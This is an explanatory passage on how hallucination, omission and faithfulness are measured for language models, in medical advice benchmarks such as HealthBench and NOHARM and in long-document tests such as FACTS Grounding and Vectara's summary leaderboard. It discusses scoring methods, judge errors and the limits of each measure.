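Real case histories contain mistakes. To test whether models notice them, researchers plant a false detail in an otherwise realistic case. For example, a history of fever and joint pain might mention a raised level of "serum coltarin", a substance that does not exist. A model fails if it explains what the raised level means or recommends treatment for it, and passes if it questions the term. Researchers judge replies against real-world facts rather than the supplied case, so the hallucination rate is the share of replies that treat the false detail as real.

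In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar gave six models 300 cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease. The models elaborated on the invented detail in between about half and four-fifths of their replies, depending on the model and the settings. Telling the models to use only validated clinical information lowered the average rate from about two-thirds to a little under half.

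These questions resemble the false-premise questions in AbstentionBench but are harder in one respect, because the user does not ask about the false detail directly and the model has to decide to question one item in a long description. Most details in a medical record are true, and a model that challenged many of them would be tiresome to use. A fair test would therefore also include the same cases with real but unfamiliar details in place of the false ones, and count how often the model wrongly questions them.

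Critics also doubt that planted details resemble medical practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies the experiment by Omar's team as unrealistic because it deliberately misrepresents facts. This is one reason the rate may not predict how often models make errors in a clinic, where few histories mention an invented disease. However, a patient may misremember the name of a drug, or a doctor may copy a wrong result into a record, and a model that accepts whatever it reads will build on those accidental errors too.

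### How HealthBench scores a conversation

Patients usually ask open questions, which have many acceptable answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for grading the reply. Scoring works as follows:

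1. The model reads the conversation and writes the next reply.
2. A judge model decides, for each criterion, whether the reply meets it. Criteria that describe something desirable have positive points, up to 10, and criteria that describe something harmful or unhelpful have negative points, down to −10.
3. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, divided by the total of the positive points available.
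4. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

Suppose a woman writes that her 70-year-old father has had a tight chest for an hour and an ache in his left arm, and asks whether it could be indigestion. The rubric and replies in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | No | Yes | No |
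| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Describes other warning signs to watch for | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether it passes | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | −6 ÷ 20 = −30% |

Reply A clearly and accurately explains what chest pain can mean, but it never tells her to call an ambulance. Reply B is two sentences long and tells her to call one. A test that counted only false statements would rate the replies equally, because neither contains any and a missing warning doesn't count as one. The rubric captures the difference because a physician decided in advance that the reply should include the warning.

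Reply A also shows a weakness in the scoring, since it earns half the available points despite omitting the only thing that matters urgently. Its score would have been even higher if the physician had added more criteria about clarity and background.

### HealthBench Professional and scores from 2026

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' own work. *MDIA* (2026) describes its 525 tasks as a selection from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. The tasks include advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research, and some are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. In 115 of them, the clinician sends a second message, for example to refine the question.

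A model can raise its score by writing longer replies, which have more chances to meet the grading criteria. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes HealthBench Professional in a larger set of medical tests and reports the adjusted score. Comparing adjusted scores with unadjusted ones would be misleading.

*Cura 1T* (2026), by the developers of the medical model Cura 1T, reports results on HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original HealthBench. The developers started from Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose open-weight model.

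| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.503 | 0.222 |
| Cura 1T | 0.662 | 0.368 |

The developers tested their own model, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation. Their error analysis is more informative, and shows that Kimi K2.6 lost most of its points by leaving out things the rubric required and few by doing things the rubric penalised. The best of several replies scored only slightly higher than the average one. The omissions were therefore consistent, and the developers had to train the model to avoid them.

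### Whether a rubric score is evidence of safety

Rubrics have advantages over exams because the conversations resemble what people actually ask, the model has to produce the advice itself, and omissions lower the score. The criteria also mostly agree with established medicine. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines.

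| Result of the comparison | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline has no information on it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline states that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical, for example because it concerns formatting | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria, or 86% after adjusting for errors by the language model that did most of the checking. The 67 criteria on which the guidelines had no information are not necessarily wrong, since guidelines don't cover everything an experienced doctor knows. The 28 criteria that contradicted a guideline matter more, because a model that followed the guideline would lose points.

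However, agreement with guidelines doesn't show that patients who follow the advice get better. A rubric score measures how closely a reply matches what physicians thought a good reply should contain. Testing whether the advice improves health would require following patients over time, which no benchmark of written replies can do.

An average can also hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models' HealthBench scores roughly doubled within a year, but that performance fell by a third when researchers scored only the worst of several replies to the same conversation. This drop matters because a patient usually asks once and doesn't know whether the reply is one of the model's better ones. The paper also reports that emergencies and requests for missing information remained weak points.

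Cura 1T's developers had a similar problem during training. One round raised the model's HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, but on the conversations where the model got worse, its score fell by an average of 0.252. The developers undid the round despite the higher overall score. Part of that fall may be chance, because replies vary between attempts and the developers were looking only at conversations with a decline. Still, a buyer who saw only the two overall averages would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

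Some benchmarks don't average scores within a case. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also includes, gives a model 100 cases in a simulated electronic health record system, where it has to find information, place orders and write up its work. A case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. There are 670 checkpoints, or about 6.7 per case. A model that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 71% of cases. Requiring every checkpoint is stricter than averaging, but it means a minor paperwork error fails a case just as a dangerous prescription does.

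A low rubric score therefore identifies advice that physicians found inadequate, but a model can score well and still give a few replies that could seriously harm someone. A hospital would need to read those replies before it relied on the model.

### Measuring the harm of missing advice

NOHARM, a benchmark from a group centred on Stanford and Harvard, measures severe failures directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) selected 100 cases across ten specialties from real requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and altered the details to protect the patients.

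For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Eight language models suggested the actions, including bad ones, and physicians checked the merged list of 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9:

- Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that the doctor should take the action. Leaving it out is an error of omission, and a 9 means that the omission could do severe harm.
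- Ratings of 1 to 3 mean that the doctor should not take the action. Recommending it is an error of commission, and a 1 means that it could do severe harm.
- Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain, and neither choice counts as an error.

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A judge model matches each model's written advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

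In Wu and colleagues' updated 2026 results, 20 leading models and four clinical search tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools, which look up medical literature before answering, had the lowest error rates.

For comparison, the researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in any case. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. By this measure, even the worst model was better than no advice, which is relevant where patients wait months for a specialist. But being better than no advice is a low standard for a model that a doctor might use in place of other sources.

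The main score combines precision and recall, and gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a doctor should take four actions in a case, and omitting one of them would be a severe error while omitting any of the other three would be a mild one. Two models each recommend three of the four actions, or 75%. The model that omits the action with the severe weight has a weighted recall of 3 ÷ 27, or 11%, while the model that omits one with a mild weight has a weighted recall of 26 ÷ 27, or 96%.

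The omission figures are probably somewhat high. The judge often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might consider too obvious to write down, although the researchers had told the models to be complete. The rates also come from a selected set of difficult outpatient questions, and Wu and colleagues caution against treating them as rates of harm to real patients.

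*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises an older study in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They found that 5% to 13% of the replies were unsafe. The difference between this result and NOHARM's doesn't show a change over time, because these questions came from patients and the NOHARM cases came from doctors seeking specialist advice.

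Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. The researchers gave GPT-5 a set of 500 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's social or demographic group. Its decisions varied with the description at least as much as those of GPT-4o, an older model. An accuracy score based on a single version of each case would not show either problem.

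### Why a count of false statements is not enough

A model that is careful about what it states can still leave out a great deal. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from commissions, where higher scores are worse. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Omission harm | Commission harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
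| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission harm (harm from statements in the answer) of the four models and Mistral Large had the highest, but GPT-5.2 had more omission harm than Mistral Large. Opus also judged the answers, so its own good result needs checking with a different judge. This does not directly affect the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large.

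An earlier study, *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, tested seven models, all now superseded, on difficult cases with stomach and bowel symptoms. Of their 1,876 replies, 685 contained hallucinations. Models with more hallucinations tended to cover less of the list of possible diagnoses, but the correlation was only −0.356 and not statistically significant. The number of hallucinations is therefore a poor guide to how much a reply leaves out.

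Hallucination counts are uncertain because doctors disagree about which errors to include. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended a drug for cancer patients on a schedule that doctors use for osteoporosis. Three of the four experts called this incorrect, and one called it a hallucination. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, did not combine their results into one figure, partly because their definitions differed so much.

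### Errors in summaries of consultations

Many doctors now use language models to write up their consultations. In this setting, a hallucination is a sentence in the note that the transcript of the consultation does not support.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check consultation notes written by a language model, sentence by sentence. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

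| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the doctors checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two error rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that a doctor would not write down. The omission rate would be higher as a share of clinically relevant sentences.

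Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, and conclude that they are more likely to affect care. This is correct for a single error, but the notes contained about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. A hospital that tracked only the hallucination rate of 1.47% would overlook most of the errors that could change a patient's treatment.

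Invented details still matter because they were most common in the part of the note that sets out the patient's plan. If an invented detail stays in the record, another model may later receive it as part of the patient's history, much like the details researchers plant on purpose.

The model's instructions made a large difference. In one set-up, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with a set-up that used structured instructions alone, this raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 across the 25 notes. In a separate series of set-ups, better instructions on headings and style reduced major omissions from 61 to none, but total hallucinations only fell from 4 to 3, so the hallucination count alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

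The researchers were testing instructions for their own product and reused the same 25 transcripts throughout, so their best results may be partly tailored to those consultations. Other studies report very different rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients. Differences in documents, models and definitions probably explain much of the range, so the lowest figure may not be typical.

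Some more recent studies report both hallucinations and omissions. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of advice on strokes, a system of several cooperating models had a hallucination rate of 20.6% and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 33.6% and 38.5% for a single model. Reporting both rates shows that the system did not reduce hallucinations simply by writing less.

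### When people use the advice

In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six NOHARM cases. They could use ordinary resources but no AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. The same judge and rubrics scored the physicians and the models.

The physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Some hardly used the tool. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats.

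This result depends partly on the scoring, which rewards complete plans. A physician who leaves out a suggestion may have forgotten it or judged that the patient did not need it. However, specialists had rated the missing recommendations as appropriate, so at least some of the omissions probably made the plans worse. The study evaluated only written plans, and no patients received treatment based on them.

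Members of the public have more difficulty. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | About 95% | Under 35% |
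| Chose the right level of care | About 56% | Under 45% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. The models had the necessary knowledge, but users often gave them incomplete information or did not pick the right suggestion from the reply. Newer models may ask better questions, so applying these percentages to them would require a new study. The gap is still a strong reason to test models with their users, because the models' results alone gave little indication of how badly people would do with them.

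Companies now offer services specifically for medical questions, such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026. Dennstädt, in *ChatGPT Health*, reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested how well the service judged urgency. Doctors wrote 60 detailed cases from 21 fields of medicine, and the service had to recommend anything from treatment at home to an immediate trip to the emergency room. The study found weaknesses in how it handled emergencies and suicide risk. Because doctors wrote the cases, the descriptions were fuller and clearer than many patients would give, so the mistakes could not be due to a user forgetting to mention a symptom.

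## Staying faithful to long documents

Doctors, lawyers and accountants often give a model a long document and ask questions about its contents. A hallucination is then a claim that the document doesn't support. Developers measure length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Some models accept a million tokens or more, but they may still make poor use of a document that long.

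### Four questions about one contract

Suppose a hospital rents its scanners under a contract of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 250 pages. A manager asks a model four questions about it, each requiring a different ability. The example is invented, including the model's mistakes.

| Ability | Request | Relevant part of the contract | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | How quickly must the supplier repair a scanner? | Clause 14 allows 48 hours | Giving the 72 hours that clause 15 allows for printers |
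| Combining passages | How much can the hospital deduct if a repair is four days late? | A yearly fee of £400,000, a deduction of 2% of the fee per day, and a later amendment that raises the deduction to 3% | Answering £32,000 instead of £48,000 because the model missed the amendment |
| Adding nothing | Summarise the supplier's right to cancel | The supplier may cancel with 90 days' notice | Adding that the notice must be in writing, as many contracts require |
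| Reporting that the answer is absent | Who pays to train the hospital's staff? | None | "The supplier" |

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might find every relevant clause and still add "in writing" from its general knowledge of contracts. A published score for "long-context accuracy" (context is the text a model receives) usually covers only one or two of the four abilities. The manager could not conclude from a high score for finding clauses that the model's summaries are reliable.

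### Finding a passage

The best-known test of whether models can find information in a long document is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The developer Greg Kamradt introduced it in 2023. He hid one sentence, the needle, in a long collection of essays by the programmer Paul Graham and asked models about it, varying the length of the text and the position of the needle. The task is easier than most real searches because the needle is unrelated to the essays around it and shares words with the question.

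Later tests made the search harder. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) gave models a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models of the time did best when it came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, added tasks such as finding several needles, tracing a value through a chain of variables, and answering questions from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents.

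NoLiMa, from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the relevant passage. A question might be which character has been to Dresden, when the text mentions only that one of them lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the sentence as relevant. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. The same difficulty arises in contracts, where the manager may ask about "cancelling" while the clause uses the older legal term "determination".

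All the models in those experiments are now out of date. Developers today often report multi-needle tests such as MRCR. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for poems about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one. *MRCR 1M*, a page on the benchmark results site LLM Stats, covers a version with about a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max has the highest score there, 0.835 out of 1, but the page lists only three models, too few to compare it with most of its competitors.

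### Combining several passages

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents, as a more realistic alternative to needle tests. The original set has 100 questions, each with about 100,000 tokens of real documents. Artificial Analysis designed the questions so that a model has to work out the answer from several places instead of copying it from one, as with the manager's question about the late repair.

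Models now do well on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* reports results on a revised version with inputs of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. If the revised version still has around 100 questions, the top two scores differ by less than one question.

The score covers only the final answer. In the original version, the judge model compares the model's answer with the official one and does not receive the documents. A reply that gives the correct deduction of £48,000 but cites the wrong clause could therefore pass.

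MLCR-AA, a benchmark from the company Wisedocs, tests something closer to professional work. A model has to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as someone reviewing an insurance claim would. A reply passes only if it is complete and no claim in it contradicts the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives the top three models on the pass rate and on each of its two parts:

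| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% |

The best pass rate is under 44%, far below the top scores on AA-LCR, and models fail for different reasons. If each figure is a share of replies, 64.8% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies were complete but only 41.7% passed, so about 23% were complete but contradicted the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, but it is not among the top three for pass rate, so at most 41.7% of its replies passed. At least 57% of its replies were therefore free of contradictions but incomplete.

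An insurer that looked only at accuracy would choose GPT-6.2 Sol and might not realise how much its replies left out. Accuracy is also narrower here than faithfulness, because it counts only contradictions. A statement that the record neither supports nor contradicts, such as "in writing" in the contract example, would not lower it.

### What length itself does

A longer document usually contains more distracting text and puts the relevant passage further from the question, so a fall in accuracy can have several causes. To separate these causes, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) kept the task fixed and added only filler.

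Researchers took short problems that models usually solve, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and sums of listed variables. They put the information at the start, filler in the middle and the question at the end. They also had the models recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still find the information but was worse at using it. It recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

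The researchers then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and in another version they masked the filler, which means that the model could not read it at all and only the distance remained. These are the results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics:

| Filler | Length of filler in tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 26,250 | 35 points |
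| Blank spaces | 30,000 | 30 points |
| Masked text | 30,000 | 15 points |

For this model and task, a little under half of the drop remained when the model had nothing to distract it. The proportions differ elsewhere. On programming tasks, Llama lost about 19 points with blank spaces and 50 points with masked text, so removing the distraction made the result worse.

The position of the information also mattered. Llama lost 48 points on sums of variables when 30,000 blank spaces separated the information from the question. When the researchers moved the spaces to the beginning, so that the information came directly before the question, it lost at most 20 points on any task. Distance from the question therefore accounts for more than half of the 48-point fall, but the model still got worse without that distance. Du and colleagues relate this to earlier work that attributes such falls to how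 models learn about position during training.

The evidence is much weaker for larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on sums of variables and fell 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0's rose 6 points on school mathematics. Newer models may be more robust, and the longest input in the experiment was less than a third as long as the hospital's contract. But the experiment does show that length alone can reduce accuracy, so a perfect score on a needle test does not guarantee that a model will use what it finds.

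As a remedy, the researchers also tried asking the model to copy out the relevant information, then giving it a new, short prompt containing only the question and the copied text. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved less, from 68.4% to 72.4% on one of RULER's question-answering tasks at 32,000 tokens.

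The hospital manager could do the same by first asking the model for the relevant clauses, then asking the question in a new chat. This works only if the model copies all of them. If it leaves out the amendment, it will calculate a deduction of £32,000, and nothing in the new chat will reveal the mistake.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests the third ability, answering from a document without adding anything. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. One request is to explain how window-cleaning robots work and how they affect human window cleaners. The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge, calculation or creative writing.

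The documents contain up to 32,000 tokens, but many may be much shorter. The four that Cheng and colleagues describe in their paper on the second version have about 900 to 2,100 tokens each. A high score is therefore evidence that a model stays faithful to a supplied document, but not necessarily to a very long one.

Version 2 uses the same requests as the first version with new judge models and revised instructions for them. Scoring works as follows:

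1. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check the reply against the document. A judge marks the reply as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.
2. The judges also decide whether the reply adequately addresses the request. If it does not, they disqualify it, and it counts as inaccurate.
3. Each judge's score is the percentage of replies that count as accurate, and the model's score is the average of the two.

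Without the second step, a model could score well by being vague. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The company's report supports this, but the reply gives none of the reasons, so the judges disqualify it.

The method still favours short replies that are long enough to qualify, even though a user might well prefer a longer one. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, a reply with 10 claims has an 82% chance of passing and one with 20 claims has a 67% chance.

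These are some of the scores from December 2025, with margins of error of about two to three points either way:

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it recalled far more facts from memory. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

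The judges make many mistakes, which limits what the percentages mean. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 replies. Their published figures imply that people rated 252 of these as grounded and 68 as not grounded, and that the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught, out of 68 | Grounded replies wrongly rejected, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 |
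| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 |

The new judges are much better at catching ungrounded replies, but they also reject many grounded ones. If they wrongly rejected grounded replies at the same rate for every model, a model whose replies were all grounded would score only about 78%. The rate probably varies between models, so 78% is not a firm ceiling. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% does not show that a quarter of its replies contained unsupported claims.

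The change of judges also means that scores from the two versions cannot be compared. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard in December 2024 with 83.6%, higher than any score in the table above. The older judges missed most ungrounded replies, so the lower scores in the table are not evidence that models have become less faithful.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

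Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a business's own documents, has run a widely cited leaderboard for summaries since 2023. It gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only that article, without inferring anything. The summary may be no longer than 20% of the original.

A detector named HHEM, a model that Vectara trained to recognise unsupported text, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard reports two main figures:

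hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ articles summarised

answer rate = articles summarised ÷ all articles

A model may decline if an article is unreadable or contains too little information. Declined articles do not count in the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining the difficult ones. A low answer rate would reveal this, and Vectara's chart of the 25 lowest hallucination rates includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%.

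By 2025, so many models had low rates on the original 1,000 articles that the leaderboard no longer separated them well. In November, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine and finance. About half are straightforward, such as a news article on coping with panic attacks. The rest are complex, such as a manual on how the voltage on a chip's pins determines how a device starts.

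Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. The five models above 10% can all reason at length before answering, and a model that draws more conclusions from an article may also put more of them in its summary, against the instructions. That might explain their higher rates, but Vectara did not compare the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

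Rates were higher for complex articles and generally higher for longer ones. The trend with length is weaker evidence than the filler experiment because the task changes too. Under the 20% limit, a longer article can have a longer summary, which has more claims and so more chances to include an unsupported one.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new dataset ends by recommending both. The articles are private, so outsiders cannot check the results. The rankings may still be right, but Vectara's commercial interest and the private articles make human checks of the detector more important.

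### How detectors compare with human readers

RAGTruth and FaithBench are sets of model replies that people have checked against the source text. Annotators marked the unsupported words in RAGTruth's nearly 18,000 replies, which include summaries and answers to questions. FaithBench uses summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard and focuses on hard cases, where popular hallucination detectors disagreed.

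Vectara tested its own hallucination detectors on RAGTruth's summaries, grouped by the length of the source text. The commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries in every group, while the free HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%.

Recall does not measure false alarms, which can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a detector catches 76% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.4%, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 12.1%. The second model's measured rate is less than twice the first's, even though it hallucinates five times as often.

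Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reported that an earlier detector was better at finding hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. But on FaithBench, a harder test, even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Their everyday error rate is lower, because FaithBench leaves out the easy cases on which the detectors agree. Close comparisons between leading models may still depend on these hard cases.

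FaithJudge, another project from Vectara's researchers, improves a judge model by showing it human-labelled summaries before it grades a new one. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates are not comparable with those on the new leaderboard, which uses different models and articles. Extending the method to new documents is expensive because people must label examples first.

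Long documents are the hardest to check. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found a severe shortage of human-labelled tests with long source texts, partly because annotators take a long time to read them. They built a test set, TRIVIA+, with longer texts than any earlier set of its kind. On the sets they tested, current detectors fell well short of the best possible performance, and an ordinary judge model did about as well as specialised detectors.

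Errors in the human labels also reduced the detectors' performance. This matters most for documents like the hospital's contract, where an annotator could easily overlook an amendment. A judge model could overlook it too, because checking a reply against 250 pages requires the same ability to find and combine passages as writing the reply.

### Faithfulness and following instructions

Fan and colleagues object that scores on tests of this kind depend on both a model's tendency to hallucinate and how well it follows the instruction to use only the document. A model that adds a true fact from memory has failed to follow the instruction, but it has not necessarily invented anything.

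FaithBench's labels support this point. Its annotators could label an addition "benign" if the document did not support it but general knowledge or common sense did, and a reader would accept or welcome it. They had a separate label for unwanted hallucinations. Two models with the same hallucination rate could therefore differ greatly in how many of their additions a reader would mind.

The objection is a good reason not to use a faithfulness score as a measure of how often a model makes things up in general. It is a weaker reason to ignore the score when choosing a model for work with documents, because the users need the model to follow that instruction. Most contracts require written notice of cancellation, but if the model adds that requirement to this one, the hospital manager may ignore a valid notice that the supplier gave by phone.

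Some users will want the extra information if they can tell where it came from. A model could summarise the clause accurately and then add, as a separate remark, that many contracts also require notice in writing. If the model was strictly told to use only the document, a judge might still mark this remark as an error. A test that counted false additions, true additions and contradictions separately would be more useful than a single rate, both to readers who want additions and to those who don't.

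### When the answer is not in the document

Confirming that a document doesn't contain an answer is harder than finding an answer that it does contain. A model can learn how quickly the supplier must repair a scanner from a single clause, but it has to take account of all 250 pages of the contract to be sure that staff training isn't covered. A clause on training the supplier's own engineers might also mislead the model.

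AbstentionBench, the large collection of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes two datasets of questions about documents that sometimes lack the answer. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and QASPER has questions about scientific papers. The people who wrote QASPER's questions had read only the title and abstract, so they sometimes asked for information that the full paper did not contain. This resembles ordinary use, because people who ask about a long document usually do not know whether it contains the answer.

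Of the two, QASPER is closer to the contract, but even its longest prompts are less than a third as long. They have about 30,000 tokens, according to Arora and colleagues, who used QASPER to test their training method. Average scores for AbstentionBench also include its many other kinds of question, so a good average is weak evidence that a model will notice a gap in a document.

The opposite error is to report that information is missing when it is present. In one example from Du and colleagues, the model had to calculate x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It correctly answered 146 when the problem was short. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it again worked out that x2 was 100, but then said it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine the answer. A test with only unanswerable questions would count this kind of reply as correct.

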